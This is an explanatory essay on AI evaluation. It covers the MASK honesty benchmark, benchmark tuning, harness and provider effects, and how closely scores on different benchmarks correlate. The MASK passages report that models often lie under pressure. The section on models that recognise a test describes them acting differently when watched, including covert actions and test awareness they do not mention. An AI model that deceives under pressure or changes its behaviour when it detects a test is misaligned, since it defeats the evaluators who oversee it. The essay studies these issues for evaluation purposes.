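A test may be free of shortcuts and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' results on AI safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, the correlation with capability was 0.81. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title means.

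The models in that comparison are now old, and a correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability, because more capable models might also be more truthful. To separate capability from honesty, evaluators need a test in which knowing more facts doesn't by itself raise a model's honesty score.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first ask a model about a fact in a neutral way to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They compare the two answers to measure honesty, and compare the model's belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

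Suppose a model says a drug failed its trial when asked neutrally. If it then says the drug passed while playing a company spokesman, it has contradicted its own belief and counts as dishonest. A model that wrongly believes the drug passed, and says so both times, counts as honest but inaccurate.

The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In some, the model is asked to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to invent statistics. In others, it is given private information and encouraged to tell the user something else. Others test whether it will stand by an earlier false statement.

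Ren and colleagues tested whether models lie under pressure and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models often lied in this test, though they did well on earlier truthfulness benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test measure different traits.

MASK infers a model's belief from what the model says in a neutral setting, so if that answer misstates the belief, the test would compare the model's other answers with the wrong belief. Some of the false statements in the test also may not be the model's own lies. A person who asks for invented statistics and gets them has not been deceived, although people who later read them might be.

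A lie rate, like a hallucination rate, can also look low because its denominator includes refusals. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests that pressure it to lie, and lies in 60 of the other 100, its lie rate is 6% across all requests but 60% across those it answered. A developer might also reduce the rate by training on scenarios similar to those in the test, without making the model more honest under other kinds of pressure.

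### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test of honesty can mislead if a model recognises it and behaves differently. Some diesel cars ran software that reduced emissions only during official tests. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because it may have learned what tests look like and what behaviour they reward.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

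*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments on the effect. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions. In 2026, Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely.

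The first two findings are stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. In the third, something else, such as an obviously dangerous request, could have caused both the remarks and the safer behaviour. Evaluators can't derive a correction for other models from any of the three.

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to count a model's remarks about tests. Beam's developers had another model do this and found significantly fewer remarks in Beam than in a rival model, Inkling 1T. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The *Model Organism* experiment shows that this is possible. Researchers trained a model to stop mentioning evaluation in its reasoning, and it remained nearly as good as the original model at inferring from clues in the prompt that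 it was being tested.

Evaluators can also make their tests resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use with traditional tests of GPT-5.2, by three measures of awareness:

- how well the model could detect an evaluation
- how often it said that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour fits its developers' intentions
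- how often it reasoned about the evaluation instead of the task

In simulated use, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. That gap is much smaller than in the traditional tests but still considerable, and the results cover only one model. The rates in real use weren't zero, partly because some users really were testing the model informally or asking for help with school assignments.

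The UK's AI Security Institute investigated which features of a test reveal to a model that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran them in their evaluation software. If a model can distinguish the copies from the originals, the clues must come mainly from the test environment rather than the task.

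Better software can't remove every clue that a scenario is a test. The researchers note that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model that has learned this could identify such a task as a likely test, however realistic the details are. Situations where a lie would do the most harm may therefore be among the hardest to test convincingly.

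A test can also differ from ordinary use in ways unrelated to test awareness. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to abstain unless confident, while most users give no such instruction. A model that follows the instruction well may guess much more often without it.

### What would support a claim of honesty

Abstention is valuable even if a high abstention rate can make a model look better than it is. A pharmacist asking about a dose is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented number. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models which know less but recognise what they don't know may be well suited to using tools, because they can look up the missing information.

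Some low or falling rates do reflect an improvement. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's hallucinations dropped sharply without a loss of accuracy. A model that gets at least as many questions right as before and far fewer wrong has become more reliable, at least on that test. Caution alone is also unlikely to explain Gemini 4 Carbon's result, since it combined a low hallucination rate with the highest overall score.

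Good results on several different kinds of test are stronger evidence of honesty than a good result on one. Refusing nearly every question would lower a model's hallucination rate but also its accuracy score, and a trick for spotting the right option in TruthfulQA doesn't help when a model has to write its own answer. If a model does well on several varied tests that it hasn't seen, no single shortcut is likely to explain all the results. Evaluation awareness could still affect all of them, so some of the tests should closely resemble ordinary use.

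A developer that reports a hallucination rate should also publish the number of correct, partially correct, wrong and missing answers, so that readers can work out how often the model answers and how often those answers are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also propose comparing results at several confidence thresholds, which would show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions at a threshold of 50% and gets 80% of them right. At a threshold of 90%, it answers 400 of those 700 and gets 94% right. About 39% of the 300 answers it dropped were wrong, compared with 6% of those it kept, so it abstained where it was less reliable. If it had dropped questions at random, it would still get about 80% of the remaining ones right.

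Accurate answers to factual questions don't show whether a model will be truthful when it is given a reason to lie. Measuring that requires tests like MASK, with varied kinds of pressure and a separate count of refusals. The scenarios should be new and unpublished, and an outside evaluator should choose the tests before seeing any results. The evaluator could then repeat some of them in simulated use. If a model lied in 2% of cases when the scenarios were obviously tests and in 10% when the same scenarios were made realistic, the higher figure would be the better guide to its honesty.

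## What a low benchmark score does and does not say about a model

A low capability score is weak evidence that a model's developer is honest, just as a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that the model is honest. Tuning raises scores, so a low score on a famous benchmark suggests that the developer didn't tune the model for it. People also take a low score to mean that the model is poor in general. Each conclusion is sometimes right, but a low score can have other causes.

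### Low scores and untuned models

Suppose developers have tuned 400 of 1,000 models and left the other 600 untuned. Suppose also that 50% of the untuned models and 30% of the tuned ones score low on a certain benchmark. The low scorers are then 300 untuned models and 120 tuned ones, so a low score raises the probability that a model is untuned from 60% to 71% (300/420).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds that a model is untuned start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A low score multiplies them by

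P(low score | untuned) / P(low score | tuned) = 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67,

which gives 2.5, or 71%. The evidence is weak because tuned models often score low too, and they can do so for several reasons:

- The model was weak to begin with. Tuning might raise its score from 30% to 45%, which is still low if its rivals score 70%.
- The tuning failed, perhaps because the practice questions were a poor match for the test.
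- The developer tuned the model to other tests. Controlled training runs have shown that a model trained on text resembling some benchmarks can fall behind on others.

A low score can even make it more likely that a model was tuned. Developers of weak models have the most to gain from tuning, so many tuned models may be weak. If 60% of the tuned models in the example (240 models) scored low, the chance that a low scorer was untuned would fall to 56%.

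Real results offer little support for treating a low score as a sign that a model or its developer didn't game the benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, the gap between a model's public and private scores was unrelated to its pass rate. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 and still lost more points when Cursor blocked access to the known fixes.

A company that doesn't tune its model for benchmarks also isn't necessarily honest. It may lack the money or skill to do so, and then advertise only the benchmarks on which its model happens to do well. Another company may train on practice questions and disclose it.

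### Prompts, harnesses and providers

A low score may also come from how someone ran the test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

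The harness matters much more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Fifteen points is about the gap between the best and worst of the six models that Cursor compared on SWE-bench Multilingual. Epoch AI found that the harness affects weaker models most, so judging a weak model by one agent test is especially risky.

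The interface an evaluator uses to send requests can change a model's score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one.

Epoch AI found the largest score differences between providers, the companies that run a model on their servers and sell access to it. Any company can host an open-weight model, so two evaluators may get different results from the same weights. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider, and averaged four runs for each. The Decoder reports that Z.ai's GLM-4.6, tested across 15 providers, scored around 80% at two of them, Together and Fireworks, and below 40% at two others, Mancer and AtlasCloud.

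That spread doesn't mean the model was half as able at some providers, because Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after up to three retries. A provider that returned no answer to half of the questions would cut a score of 80% to 40%. In many of the failures, providers refused requests because too many had arrived, or sent back answers that were empty or cut off early. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI used it directly, but it produced both kinds of error when the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers.

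Epoch AI doesn't normally mark failed requests as wrong on its own leaderboard, but it did so here to compare the providers. An evaluator who overlooked the failures, however, would publish a figure near 40% as the model's ability. Some faults are harder to notice than an empty answer. Amazon's service didn't receive the setting that controls how much gpt-oss reasons before it answers, so the model performed equally well at all three levels.

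New models suffer most, because providers fix such faults over the months after a release. Unfortunately, this is also when evaluators most want results.

Most of these faults lower a score. A bad connection can stop a model from returning a correct answer, but it can't supply one. A harness unfairly raises a score mainly when it lets the model access the answers. The test itself can also lower a score, for example by rejecting working code or counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

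### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

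The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface. The model writes notes as it plays and carries forward only what is in them. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows long, this harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

The two headline figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

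| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% or 98.0% depending on the harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, it cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

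OpenAI had raised the problem in July, before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

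OpenAI benefits from a higher score, so its account alone would deserve some caution, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar effect. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms and also tests how well a model decides what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, so its score matters more to customers who use those features.

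Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including the site's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

Sol's low score was therefore only partly due to the set-up. Even with both settings on, it scored 38.3%, still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

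### How closely scores on different tests agree

A model that scores low on a properly run test is probably weak at the tasks in that test. Whether we can infer that it is also weak at other tasks depends on how closely scores on different tests correlate.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. If the scores followed a bell curve, a model in the bottom half on one test would also be in the bottom half on another about 77% of the time. A low score on one test is therefore evidence that a model will do poorly on another, but it would mislead in almost a quarter of cases.

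These correlations probably overstate how useful a score is for choosing between current models. Some of the benchmarks include models released years apart, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, which almost any test will rank in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

Researchers assess construct validity partly by checking how well tests agree. Two mathematics tests should agree if both measure mathematical ability. They should also agree less with a history test, or they may be measuring something more general. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Epoch AI's results meet the first better than the second. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for those of different types, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another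 mathematics test does.

### Factors behind 19 tasks

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to identify which abilities explain a set of benchmark scores. He used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face, for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, naming a shape from the code that draws it and solving logic puzzles.

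The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it varied widely from pair to pair. Two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list had a correlation of 0.93. A sports task and a logic puzzle about liars, which have little in common, had a correlation of 0.11, so a low score on one would barely help predict the score on the other.

Much of the agreement came from size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns controlled for each model's parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48. An analysis that ignores size may therefore find a "general ability" that largely measures how big the models are. In a standard factor analysis of the scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks, and it rose with model size.

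Kearns proposed a model that treats size as a cause of ability:

B′ = L[w log n] + E.

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each ability, and L is how much each task depends on each ability. E covers everything else, including quirks of a task's wording. B′ is the scores after a transformation to account for their rising slowly near the bottom and top of the scale and faster in between.

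This analysis found three smaller factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The transformation seems to have caused most of this change, because the same analysis without size gave almost the same three shares. Either way, even one benchmark appears to measure several abilities, and a model can be weak in one and adequate in another.

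Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. His model had a lower average error than an existing method that also combines scores from other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), although the thesis's abstract presents it as an improvement. But on all 19 tasks, his model predicted the highest scores more accurately than a formula that used only the number of parameters.

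In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They warn that many are variants of a few originals, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

### Predicting one benchmark from another

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looked at leading models instead. He collected programming scores on SWE-bench Verified and science scores on GPQA Diamond for 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the line that best fitted the data was

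GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4.

For a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicts about 77% on GPQA Diamond. But the 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either way, from a mediocre 61% to an excellent 93%.

Among the best models, a programming score was even less useful for predicting a GPQA Diamond score. The top five were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. By the formula, their GPQA Diamond scores should have differed by about 0.7 points, but the actual spread was 9.1 points.

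Amin mostly used scores that developers published themselves, so the set-ups differ and some of the scores may be inflated. He reports that the scores of five later models fell within the prediction interval, but the interval is 32 points wide, so a score could easily fall within it.

Several scores together predict a model's other results much better than one score does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. They found that a model's results depend largely on two underlying numbers. Using a model's scores on five benchmarks, which cover science, general knowledge, competitive programming and abstract puzzles, they could predict its remaining scores with a median error of about 4 points.

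A median error of 4 points means half of the predictions were off by more than 4 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that, unlike predicting a score, running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it may have been trained on the test.

### Why scores correlate, and how tuning breaks the pattern

Model size is one reason that benchmark scores agree. Epoch AI considers two broader explanations. A single underlying ability may improve a model's performance on almost every task. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

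If one general ability governs all of a model's skills, a low score on any good test suggests that the model will do poorly on other tests too. If developers instead have to work on each skill separately, a low score may only show that the model's developer neglected the skill being tested.

There is some evidence that a low score can reflect a developer's neglect of an area. After Epoch AI accounted for general capability, the clearest remaining pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They did relatively well on agent tasks and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming agents. Those mathematics scores don't show that the models were poor in general, or that Anthropic had made no effort to raise scores elsewhere.

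Hardy and colleagues combine a general factor with separate factors for each benchmark. In simplified form, a model's tendency to get a question right is

λg + κf + ε,

where g is its general ability, f its particular aptitude for that benchmark and ε everything else. The weights λ and κ describe how much the question depends on each. Better training raises g, and with it the scores on every test. Tuning to one benchmark mainly raises f for that benchmark, so the tuned model scores higher there than its other results would predict.

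Evaluators can look for tuning this way, but the method isn't very sensitive. Suppose a model would score 60% on SWE-bench Verified and 77% on GPQA Diamond, exactly on Amin's line. Its developer then tunes it until it reaches 80% on SWE-bench Verified, without making it better at science. The formula now predicts about 87% on GPQA Diamond, so the model falls 10 points short. That is within the 16-point margin, so evaluators couldn't distinguish the shortfall from ordinary variation.

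A reader who trusted the 80% might also take the 77% as a sign that the model was weak in science, when the anomaly was the inflated programming score. Amin's data can't show how often this happens, because outsiders don't know which of the 34 models had been tuned by their developers.

A departure from the pattern can also have an innocent explanation. A developer may have specialised in one kind of work, as Anthropic apparently did. The amount of computation can also matter. The same GPT-5.4 model moved 7.8 points relative to Amin's line when it ran at a higher setting. However, a developer that tunes equally to every popular benchmark will produce no departure.

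### When a low score does mean weakness

Low scores are still informative. If a model does badly on several related tests, and each was set up properly, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the skill.

Suppose 30% of models are weak at programming. On a coding benchmark, 80% of the weak models score low, and so do 20% of the capable ones, which might be unlucky or poorly suited to the format. One low score raises the chance that a model is weak from 30% to 63%. A second raises it to 87%, and a third to 96%.

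This calculation assumes the three results are independent. If an evaluator ran all three tests through a provider that cut off long answers, the second and third low scores would add almost no evidence. The tests should therefore come from different makers, and the evaluator should use more than one harness. For an open-weight model, trying a second provider also helps.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come close to this standard, since the two models had the two lowest scores on both the public and the private coding test. CAISI used its own servers, so an outside provider can't have caused the low scores, though CAISI's own set-up could have.

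The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure from Epoch AI, pools 41 benchmarks and accounts for their difficulty. A low position on the index is much better evidence of general weakness than a low score on a single test. Correlations between the index and the individual benchmarks that Epoch AI examined ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each benchmark counts towards the index.

An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score can first try to reproduce a result the developer published, using the developer's recommended settings. Reading some of the failed attempts also helps, because empty or truncated answers suggest a problem with the set-up, while complete answers with reasoning mistakes suggest a weakness in the model.

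General quality may not matter much to a buyer with one use in mind. A company that needs help with advanced mathematics has good reason to avoid a model that repeatedly fails at it, even if the model writes software very well.
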